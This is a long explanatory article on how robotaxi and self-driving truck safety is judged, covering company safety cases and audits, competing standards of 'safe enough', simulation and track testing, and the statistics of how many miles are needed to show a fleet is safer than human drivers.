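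A mileage cap limits expected harm, which is the rate of harm multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose engineers can't tell whether a new version will cause 0.1 or 0.3 serious injuries per million miles. Over 20 million miles, they should expect between two and six injuries. A cap of 2 million miles reduces that to between 0.2 and 0.6 while they learn more. But the cap doesn't make any single mile safer, so a cyclist who meets one of the cars faces the same danger with or without it.

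A staged rollout can reveal some problems much sooner than others. For example, if a fleet drives four million miles a week and a twentieth of it gets the new version, that version covers 200,000 miles a week. At the IIHS rate of one police-reportable crash per 780,000 miles, engineers would expect roughly one such crash in four weeks, which is far too few to show whether the rate has doubled. But they could notice a rise in frequent events, such as needless stops, within days.

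### What outsiders cannot check

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, and one criterion has "X%" in place of a figure. They say that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use, and they refer to other Waymo papers for examples of how the company sets some of its targets. This is a reasonable way to begin work on a shared standard, but readers can't tell whether a "minimum passing score" is demanding or easy.

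Waymo also has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total currently impossible, so senior staff weigh the results by judgement. This seems hard to avoid, because there is no obvious way to measure a cybersecurity weakness against a tendency to block fire engines. No criterion formally outranks the others, and Waymo seldom finds a risk unreasonable because of one failing indicator, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Outsiders can't know when a strong result has outweighed a weak one, or whether it should have, without seeing the results and the reasoning.

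Waymo also writes and reviews its safety case internally. Safety specialists who didn't develop or run the evaluation methods write it, experts from around the company check it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separation should catch some mistakes that the people behind the methods would overlook, but everyone involved works for a company that wants to expand. Waymo's public documents mainly explain its approach, and Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe their paper as "a methods paper, not a results paper".

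### Aurora's claims and the outside audits

Aurora has published the claims in its safety case framework, so outsiders can at least look for missing topics. The top claim in Aurora's framework is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicle is proficient, meaning acceptably safe in normal operation.
- It is fail-safe, meaning acceptably safe when something breaks.
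- The company keeps improving it by evaluating and resolving every safety problem it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk.
- The vehicle is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

Most of the evidence for these claims is private. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) refers to a "performance bar" for each launch but doesn't give its value. According to the report, when the system fails a test of one of its requirements, staff identify the risk and then resolve it, reduce it or ask the company's Safety Review Board to accept it. A completed safety case can therefore contain risks that the board has accepted. Like Waymo's Safety Board, Aurora's board can attach restrictions to an approval. It can also postpone the launch.

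Waymo and Aurora have both hired outside reviewers. Waymo (2024) announced that the first, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, had reviewed its work with emergency services. Waymo (2025) then reported that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and remote assistance. TÜV SÜD also examined Aurora's safety management system, its company-wide policies and responsibilities for safety. More recently, Edge Case, a US firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case.

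| Company | Reviewer | What the reviewer examined | Main yardsticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | TÜV SÜD | programme for first responders | industry best practice |
| Waymo | TÜV SÜD | safety case policies, with staff interviews to check that people follow them | AVSC best practice, ISO 15026-2 |
| Waymo | TÜV SÜD | training and practice in remote assistance, including a visit of several days | AVSC best practice |
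| Aurora | TÜV SÜD | safety management system, with interviews up to the chief executive | AVSC guidance |
| Aurora | Edge Case | structure of the whole safety case, and a sample of its claims | UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC best practice |

None of these announcements mentions a reviewer testing how the vehicles drive. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme is evidence that staff follow the written policies when they create claims, gather evidence and manage the whole process, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular claim is true. In the snow example, such an auditor could confirm that the right people had filed, reviewed and signed off the 1,000 recordings even if they all showed storms in daylight.

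Edge Case went further, because it looked at the support for individual claims and chose for itself which ones to examine. Such a check can find more if the sample is larger, but the announcement doesn't give the sample size. Suppose five of 500 claims have weak evidence and a reviewer picks 50 at random. The sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. A skilled reviewer would do better by concentrating on the claims most likely to be weak.

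The reviewers also have ties to the industry. Aurora retained Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case states that Urmson plays no part in choosing projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. AVSC, whose guidance appears in most rows of the table, is an industry consortium, and Aurora contributed to its best practice for safety cases, according to Aurora's *Guiding the industry*. These companies have much of the relevant expertise, so their involvement is hard to avoid, but it means that they helped write the guidance they were then judged to meet.

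This kind of review is still new. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) says that systematic methods for evaluating safety cases are underdeveloped, although considerable effort has gone into constructing them. Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, has also hired Edge Case to assess its safety case framework and its criteria for sufficient evidence. In a more informative audit, the reviewer would receive the targets and results for a specific release, and the public would learn whether the reviewer agreed with the decision.

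### How safe is safe enough?

Even a flawless review only shows that a system meets the standard its reviewers chose. A company could require the system to be safer than the average human driver, or to drive as a careful and competent person would. It could also require that the system have no unreasonable failure of any one kind, such as repeatedly entering flooded roads.

The first standard has the advantage of counting actual harm, but the average is easy to get wrong. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so a careless choice of roads could make a mediocre system look excellent. They also describe a "risk subsidy," in which a new car's automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes while its self-driving software causes a smaller number. The car still beats an average that includes many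 older vehicles without automatic braking, although it would be safer with the self-driving software switched off.

It is also unclear how much safer than human drivers people want automated vehicles to be. Koopman and Widen cite 2018 research by Liu and colleagues, which suggested that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only after a hundredfold improvement.

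*Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, an essay in a newsletter that Koopman produces with Junko Yoshida, defends the second standard. It argues that society wants careful and competent drivers, which involves much more than a low number of crashes. This standard applies to how the car behaves on every occasion, even when nobody gets hurt. It also requires more than avoiding blame. Koopman and Widen give an example based on a real robotaxi crash. An automated car turns left at night across the path of a speeding vehicle, because the lane markings require that vehicle to turn off. The vehicle doesn't turn off, the automated car stops in front of it, and they collide. The speeding driver may bear more of the legal blame, but a careful driver would have waited to turn.

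For this reason, Koopman and Widen want companies to pass two comparisons with human drivers, one for crashes that are the vehicle's fault and one for all crashes. The second standard is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what a careful driver would have done in thousands of situations, and reasonable people may disagree.

The third standard resembles a recall, in which regulators identify a specific defect and the manufacturer repairs it. This works well for a car that drives into floodwater, but badly for a system that is slightly worse than it should be at everything. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads would probably become more dangerous, because young drivers are riskier than mature ones, but investigators might find no single defect to repair.

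### The case for deploying early

In a 2017 report for RAND, a US research institute, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued against waiting for nearly perfect vehicles. According to Koopman and Widen, the report popularised the idea that companies should deploy the technology once it is 10% safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If automated cars did all the driving and were 10% safer, each year spent waiting for a better system would mean about 4,000 more deaths. Real fleets grow slowly, so far fewer lives would be saved at first, but the people who die during a delay matter as much as those a robotaxi might kill.

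The argument depends on knowing that the system is 10% safer, but at launch this is a prediction. A defective update could also cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdrew it. Some advocates go further and would accept a higher death rate at first to reach a much lower one sooner. Koopman and Widen object that this puts current road users at risk to benefit future ones, and the benefit may never arrive.

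Koopman's main objection, which partly concerns negligence, would apply even if everyone knew that the average was good. When a driver runs a red light and kills somebody, a court asks what the driver did on that occasion. A clean record may reduce the sentence, but it doesn't excuse the act. Koopman and Widen write that a person who has saved 1,000 lives does not "get a coupon for one free homicide". They think the same should hold for a computer driver that has halved the death rate.

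The other part is who bears the risk. Koopman imagines a world in which robotaxi passengers never die but three times as many pedestrians do. US drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so total road deaths would be about 22,600, well below today's 40,000. But much of the risk would shift from people who could afford the rides to people on foot.

Koopman often presents these as reasons the public would reject the technology, but an unpopular policy can still be right. A supporter of early deployment could answer that over 17,000 fewer people would die each year in the imagined world, and that refusing it would also sacrifice people who had no say. The objection is stronger as a point about fairness, because the pedestrians would face a new danger and get little in return. It is strongest when the company could remove the danger at reasonable cost but hasn't.

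Koopman proposes a set of minimum thresholds and says a system must meet all of them. They include average safety no worse than that of human drivers, competent defensive driving, no substantial extra risk for any identifiable group, obedience to traffic law unless there is good reason to break it, and no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls. Once a system meets them all, he sees no reason to hold it back. He also wants companies to avoid raising total deaths by drawing people away from public transport. That is a sensible aim for a city, but a company can hardly test for it when reviewing a software update.

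Favarò and colleagues say that a company needs to measure both average outcomes and how well the system behaves in single events, and they call choosing between the two a "false choice". They are right, since a low crash rate can hide a serious defect, and a system that passes every test scenario may still crash too often in situations that nobody tested. Waymo's criteria include both kinds of measure, covering predicted crash rates as well as traffic law and the treatment of pedestrians.

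Koopman and Waymo therefore agree on much of what a company should measure, but they differ over whether a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another. Suppose a new release would cut injuries by 80% but would sometimes drive past stopped school buses. Under Koopman's rule, the company would have to correct the fault, or keep the cars away from school buses, before launching. Waymo's Safety Board could require the same, and it could narrow the ODD instead of rejecting the whole release. But Waymo's published criteria would also allow the board to weigh the fault against the reduction in injuries and approve the release as it stands.

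## What can simulation and track tests show before deployment?

A company has to create dangerous situations artificially to test each new version of its software, because it can't wait for them to happen, as when a child runs in front of the car. It stages them on a closed track or simulates them on a computer, then infers from the results how the car will behave on the road. These tests can reveal a fault quickly, but showing that a car is safe is much harder, because a good result is reliable only to the extent that the test matches the road.

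### Collecting and replaying conflicts

Waymo's collision avoidance testing, one of the twelve criteria in its readiness review, covers conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written by Waymo employees, explains how the company builds its collection of these conflicts. Engineers list combinations of road user, movement and road layout, and drop those that can't cause a conflict or that lie outside the ODD. They compare the list with databases of crashes involving human drivers and recordings of ordinary driving, and later with conflicts that Waymo's cars meet during testing.

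When Waymo was preparing to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco, it found that its cars were 50 times as likely to encounter crowds of more than 20 pedestrians in San Francisco, so it needed scenarios in which somebody suddenly steps out of a crowd. Staff acted these out on a closed track while a car recorded them with its sensors. In the simulator, engineers can change the positions and speeds in these recordings to make the conflict more urgent than would be safe with people on the track. The software under test receives the sensor data and selects the car's actions, and the simulator calculates the car's path. If a conflict is too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as one involving high speeds or a tram, engineers create the whole scene in software.

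The collection for San Francisco and central Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. To look for gaps, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments in road testing when a safety driver had taken over. The collection didn't cover 106 (25%) of them. In nearly half of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a new way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the review shows that a systematic search can miss many of them.

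A pass rate on these scenarios can't be converted into a crash rate, because engineers choose the scenarios for their difficulty and don't weight them by how often they occur. They favour conflicts that an attentive driver might or might not avoid, since very easy and hopeless ones don't separate good drivers from bad. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that to estimate risk, a tester must multiply how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and by the harm the crash would do, then add up the results. Kusano and colleagues say their method isn't meant to estimate risk.

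### Scoring the car against an attentive driver

Some crashes are unavoidable, so a simulated crash doesn't prove that the software is at fault. Waymo therefore runs the same conflicts with NIEON, its model of an unimpaired and watchful driver. NIEON's response times come from data on real drivers, who react sooner when a hazard develops abruptly. The simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses the best result for NIEON, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

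Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. To pass, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON in each group. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for most people outside cars and 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo also gives NIEON a faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter for those conflicts. The software for San Francisco and Phoenix passed.

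Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, along with a small study that SAE published in April 2026. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler and replaced the responding driver with Waymo's software. The software prevented 12 of 16 collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%. A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The software's lower remaining risk in all 16 cases is more persuasive, though the cases all came from one suburban area.

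A comparison with NIEON tests only the response to a conflict, because NIEON starts with the speed and position of the car being tested. If the car approaches a blind corner too fast, so does NIEON, and both may crash. Kusano and colleagues report a related case in which a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian scenarios, because it braked early where the old one had passed close by. The change also altered NIEON's starting point, and the release still met the standard. Waymo's reviewers judged the new behaviour more cautious and approved it. They may have been right, but the case shows that a car can keep passing a relative test while having more simulated collisions than before.

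### The 2026 reference driver

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a fuller model called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. ReD also selects between braking and swerving, and can revise that choice as the situation develops. Unlike NIEON, it can model a driver who slows down before a conflict begins. ReD needs no hand-written rules for each scenario, so Waymo can apply it to thousands. The company has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, which lets outsiders examine the model.

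*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. The modelled driver repeatedly predicts how the scene might unfold, assuming that other people will follow the rules until they visibly break them. It keeps to its plan until it has built up enough evidence that the plan is failing. In one example, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes hard. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to abandon its plan and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, so it starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

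Schumann and colleagues tuned the model on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model generalizes beyond the conflicts used to tune it, although each conflict involved only one other vehicle, which never reacted to the driver.

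The model also crashes in situations where people do. In one version of the oncoming-car conflict, the other car's path left no clear way out. Most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When it could evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. A computer can evaluate far more plans than a person can, so a robotaxi could match this model in such a conflict and still have many crashes that better planning would have avoided. Matching a competent human is therefore a sensible minimum here, but a weak target. Waymo may use different settings in its own version, and its announcement gives no results comparing its cars with ReD.

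### Replayed logs and closed-loop simulation

The simplest simulation replays a recording of a real drive, called a log. The software being tested controls its own car, while everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes what-if simulations of real conflicts. In one, a lorry fails to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated car brakes from 44 to 31 mph.

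Replay works for a few seconds but becomes misleading once the tested car departs from the log. If the original car drove on but the new version brakes, a van behind it may keep its recorded speed and hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Waymo's scenario test leaves impacts to the rear of its car out of the collision count, although they can still count as serious injury events. It also ignores later crashes that the car's evasive action might cause among road users outside the original conflict. These choices keep the test simple, but they mean a car that brakes too readily may receive little penalty for causing minor crashes behind it.

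In closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the driving system being tested. A van can brake, and a driver in the next lane can make room or refuse to. The test can therefore cover a whole merge or a whole trip, but its result depends on a model of human behaviour. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. False confidence, the worse error for safety, arises when a simulator is gentler than reality and hides real failures. False alarms are simulated failures that wouldn't happen on the road, and engineers waste time on them.

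### What generated worlds add

A log also contains only the images recorded along the original route, so it has none from the simulated car's position if that car takes a different one. Engineers can use the log to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and generate the missing images, but these are no longer accurate when the car moves too far from the original path.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates new camera and lidar data as the car moves. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to produce interactive scenes. Engineers can control what the Waymo car does, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a change in words, such as adding snow. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded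 cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

Simulation greatly extends the range of conditions that Waymo can test. But if its cars have never met an elephant, engineers have no real lidar data to compare with the simulated version. A failed test still gives them something useful to investigate, but a pass is much weaker evidence because the simulated elephant might be easier to detect than a real one.

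In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Koopman similarly objects, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models "will most certainly lead to deaths". Her warning applies most clearly to a company that checks its simulator only against other simulations. Waymo has real recordings to check against. It told Axios that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism so far, but it hasn't shared those measurements.

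### An outside test of known dangers

Researchers at the University of Michigan and their partners have designed a test that outsiders can run without seeing a company's code. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (2026) gives the results. The researchers tried the test on Autoware, an open-source ADS, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track.

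The method begins with a competency test, similar to a human driving test, that covers 14 skills, such as following another car and turning left across traffic. For each skill, the researchers use data on human driving to choose cases of varying difficulty. When a car cuts in, for example, they calculate how hard the tested car must brake to avoid it and compare this with how hard people brake in the same situation. They leave out trivial cases and those in which nobody could avoid a crash. The system attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

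Autoware passed 6 of the 14. The table shows some of the results.

| Skill | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% | fail |
| Other vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 56% | fail |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | fail |
| Person crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | pass |
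| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | pass |

The number of passes doesn't show how widely the failures varied. Autoware collided in 3% of runs on one failed skill and 79% on another. It also passed some skills by being very cautious. It overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins, which could get it hit from behind in real traffic.

Liu and colleagues treat a skill as certified, at a stated level of confidence, when the system passes every test case. Their calculation assumes that a system which passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and in the cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This assumption is generous for software that learned to drive, because a small change in the scene can change its decision. In the Michigan researchers' own results, Autoware sometimes got stuck while planning a new path in a roundabout, but only when another vehicle was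 in one particular position relative to it. A test of a few dozen cases could easily miss a fault like that.

### A statistical test in dangerous traffic

The researchers found the roundabout fault with a second test, in which the car drives whole laps among simulated traffic. The simulated drivers occasionally make mistakes, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle. If they made mistakes only as often as real drivers do, almost every lap would be uneventful. So at critical moments the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the tested car and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the rest of the traffic drives normally.

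This produces far too many crashes, and the researchers correct for that with a standard statistical method called importance sampling. They count each crash as less than one, according to how much more likely they made the events that led to it:

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *wᵢcᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of test runs, and *cᵢ* is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of that run's events is *p*(*xᵢ*) in natural traffic and *q*(*xᵢ*) in the test. If the simulator changes the probabilities at several moments in a run, the weight *wᵢ* is the product of the ratios at those moments. Dividing the weighted total by miles instead of runs gives a rate per mile.

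For example, suppose a hazard occurs naturally once every 10,000 miles and the simulator generates it once every 10 miles. The hazard is then 1,000 times as common as in natural traffic, so each resulting crash counts as 0.001 of a crash. If the car has 5 such crashes in 10,000 test miles, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, which is one crash per two million miles. The test contained about 1,000 of these hazards, and a car in natural traffic would have to drive about 10 million miles to meet that many.

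The method greatly reduces the driving needed, but it relies on knowing how often the hazard occurs in natural traffic. If the hazard occurs once in 1,000 miles rather than the assumed 10,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, although the test would look the same. A hazard that the traffic model leaves out, such as a loose dog, adds nothing to the estimate however often it occurs on real roads. Liu and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, which is correct if their model of natural traffic is accurate.

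Researchers estimated from about 3,500 laps that Autoware would have 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ that they used for comparison. An earlier paper from the same project, *TeraSim* (2025), gave 4.16 × 10⁻³ for Autoware and 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ for people, a ratio of about 2,000. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but Autoware had a far higher crash rate than people in both estimates.

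The crashes and stoppages also revealed specific faults. Autoware took its right of way when another driver clearly wasn't going to yield. It also stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. The developers fixed the roundabout fault after the researchers reported it.

### What the Michigan results imply for commercial systems

Autoware's crash rate can't be applied to Waymo or any other commercial operator, because those operators use different software. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match commercial systems. They also gave Autoware the correct position of every object instead of making it use its own sensors. The result therefore measures only Autoware's decisions, and perception errors would probably have added more crashes. Autoware's failures also don't show that commercial systems would do better. The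 study does show that outsiders can find serious faults without the developer's code, so commercial operators could submit their systems to the same test.

Liu and colleagues tested one commercial system on the physical track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 with its own sensors. It faced a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that the car could safely drive over. It passed all ten cases, which covered two skills, but a car that failed one such case in ten would still have a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. The trial is too small to judge Tesla's system, and the researchers present it as a demonstration that their test works on a real car.

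Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors but are slow to set up, so testers sometimes combine them with simulation. The Michigan researchers ran Autoware in a real Lincoln on an otherwise empty track and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The car crashed into virtual vehicles, much as it had in the simulator. The researchers again gave Autoware the positions of other vehicles directly. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, inserts virtual road users into the live lidar and camera data of a real truck, so the test also covers the truck's perception software.

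### Do simulated results predict real ones?

Waabi has published the best-known figure for how closely a simulator matches reality. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes a paired test. Waabi records a real drive, recreates its opening moments in the simulator and lets the same software drive on from there. It then measures how far the simulated truck's path departs from the real one:

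realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7% for its simulator. In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun says that when a truck advances 30 metres, the simulator can predict its position to within 10 centimetres. Waabi uses snippets of about 20 seconds, in which a truck at highway speed covers about 600 metres. If the error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach about two metres by the end, enough to turn a near miss into a crash or the reverse.

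An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If 99% of the snippets matched perfectly and the remaining 1% were off by 30%, the score would still be 99.7%. The five examples in Urtasun's article are routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes and taking an exit. Jamie Shotton, the chief scientist at Wayve, called the score a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details. A separate score for hard braking and near misses would be more useful for judging safety.

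Paired tests are still better than comparing totals, as Urtasun argues. A truck might brake hard equally often on the road and in the simulator but for different reasons, such as imaginary pedestrians in one and scraps of tyre in the other. Waymo's 2022 check on its simulator has a similar weakness. Before each new driverless launch, the company reran about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. It required at least as many collisions in the simulator as on the track, and in most scenarios the simulated car had to be level with the real one or further ahead. These rules guard against a simulator that makes the software look too safe overall. But as Kusano and colleagues describe them, they don't require the same scenarios to end in a collision both in the simulator and on the track. The check also used only soft targets such as mannequins, so it couldn't cover high-speed crashes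 between vehicles.

Published research has similar gaps. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% included some validation or measurement, but only 61 studies examined more than one of four areas: what the sensors perceive, how the system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. More realistic camera images help, but they don't establish that a car that passes in simulation would pass on the road.

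Comparisons of predicted and observed crash rates are more useful for safety decisions. Simulated human drivers in the Michigan simulator crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in real crash data. But the researchers had adjusted the rates of simulated mistakes to match real crash statistics, which partly explains the close agreement. The comparison also covers only human drivers, so it doesn't show whether the simulator would accurately predict a particular robotaxi's crash rate.

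*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) shows how much simulated crash rates depend on the modelling of rare behaviour. A simulation that used a bell curve for random variation in human driving, which makes extreme actions extremely rare, produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles. The real rate of about 2 per million miles would have produced around 70. A distribution with more extreme actions gave 3.1 crashes per million miles, about 55% above the real rate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Such a large gap can be insignificant only if the simulation produced very few crashes, so the result only loosely supports the model. The same approach gave 1.3 crashes per million miles for automated vehicles, again without a significant difference from real figures, but it used a statistical model of how automated vehicles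 behave, not any company's software.

A company can test its simulator more rigorously on events that happen often enough to be counted. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) works through an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator's rate must be shown to be within two percentage points of the real one. These samples are too small to rule out a larger difference, so the simulator fails. Engineers improve it, and it passes with 58 near misses in a new set of 2,000 (2.9%). They then use it for 50,000 scenarios. The real rate could still be well above the simulated one, because two percentage points is a wide margin when the rate itself is about 3%.

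The same check is impractical for serious crashes, because 500 ordinary road scenarios will almost certainly contain none. Engineers can confirm that a simulator predicts near misses, but they have to assume that it also correctly models how near misses become crashes. Waymo, which already predicts crash rates as part of its readiness review, could let outsiders test that assumption by publishing the prediction for each release before launch and the observed rate afterwards. The comparison might be informative within months for minor crashes, but it would take far longer for deaths, because even human drivers cause so few per mile.

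## How many miles does it take to show that a robotaxi is safer than people?

The number of miles needed depends mostly on how often the type of harm happens. A few million miles can be enough to show that a robotaxi fleet is involved in fewer injuries than human drivers. Deaths are so rare that the same comparison takes hundreds of millions of miles, or sometimes billions.

### The rule of three

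Suppose that crashes of some kind happen independently of each other, at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The number of crashes in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of having none is

*P*(0) = *e*^(−*λn*)

A fleet with no crashes may simply have been lucky. To limit that possibility, statisticians look for the rate at which such luck would have only a 5% chance. Setting *e*^(−*λn*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *λ* gives

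*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the crash rate, and the shortcut 3/*n* is called the rule of three. After a million miles without a crash, the bound is three crashes per million miles, so a short crash-free record rules out only high crash rates.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied an equivalent calculation to deaths. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

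Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before launch. A commercial fleet accumulates miles much faster. Waymo (2026) reported in March that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the cars drive those miles in commercial service, so the public is exposed to the risk before the company has finished measuring it.

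The figure of 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million.

### Why frequent outcomes settle sooner

The strength of the evidence depends on how many events the human rate would produce over the same distance. People report about 70 times as many injuries as deaths per mile, so a fleet needs only about a seventieth of the miles to reach the same bound. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance for three outcomes and three increasingly hard tasks:

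| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

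A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result after the 11 billion miles in the last row, but only a 50% chance after 5 billion.

A larger improvement is much easier to detect. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the last row simplifies to

*n* ≈ 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*²*H*)

where *H* is the human rate per mile and *A* is the improvement, such as 0.2 for 20%. The formula relies on an approximation that needs around 30 events or more. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths it gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a perfect record takes 275 million. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million.

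Waymo's early results in Atlanta show the same pattern on a small scale. After 5.4 million miles, Waymo reported 94% fewer airbag-deployment crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and both differences were statistically significant. The benchmark predicted only about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of that result.

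### Serious injuries: about 3 crashes against 50

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on a public web page, which it updates every few months. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than expected from its human-driver benchmark, a reduction of 94%. Those figures imply that its cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 50.

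Three is a small number, so chance could have affected it a good deal. The exact 95% Poisson interval for three events runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the long-run average were 8.77, a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of three crashes or fewer, and if it were 0.62, only a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing by the benchmark gives

0.62 / 50 ≈ 1% and 8.77 / 50 ≈ 18%

The reduction is therefore between roughly 82% and 99%, if the benchmark is exactly right.

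The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates, adjusted to match where Waymo drives. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so chance hardly affects the benchmark, but a mistake in the adjustment could. The error would have to be very large to reverse the result. If the true figure were 25 crashes instead of 50, the upper limit would be 8.77 / 25, or 35%, which is still a reduction of at least 65%.

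### Fatal crashes

At least three fatal crashes have involved a Waymo with no human driver, and all three cars were empty.

In January 2025, a speeding vehicle ran into a line of cars at a traffic light in San Francisco, and a stationary Waymo was hit from behind in the chain of impacts. The crash killed a passenger in another vehicle. According to NBC Bay Area, it was the first fatal US collision to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

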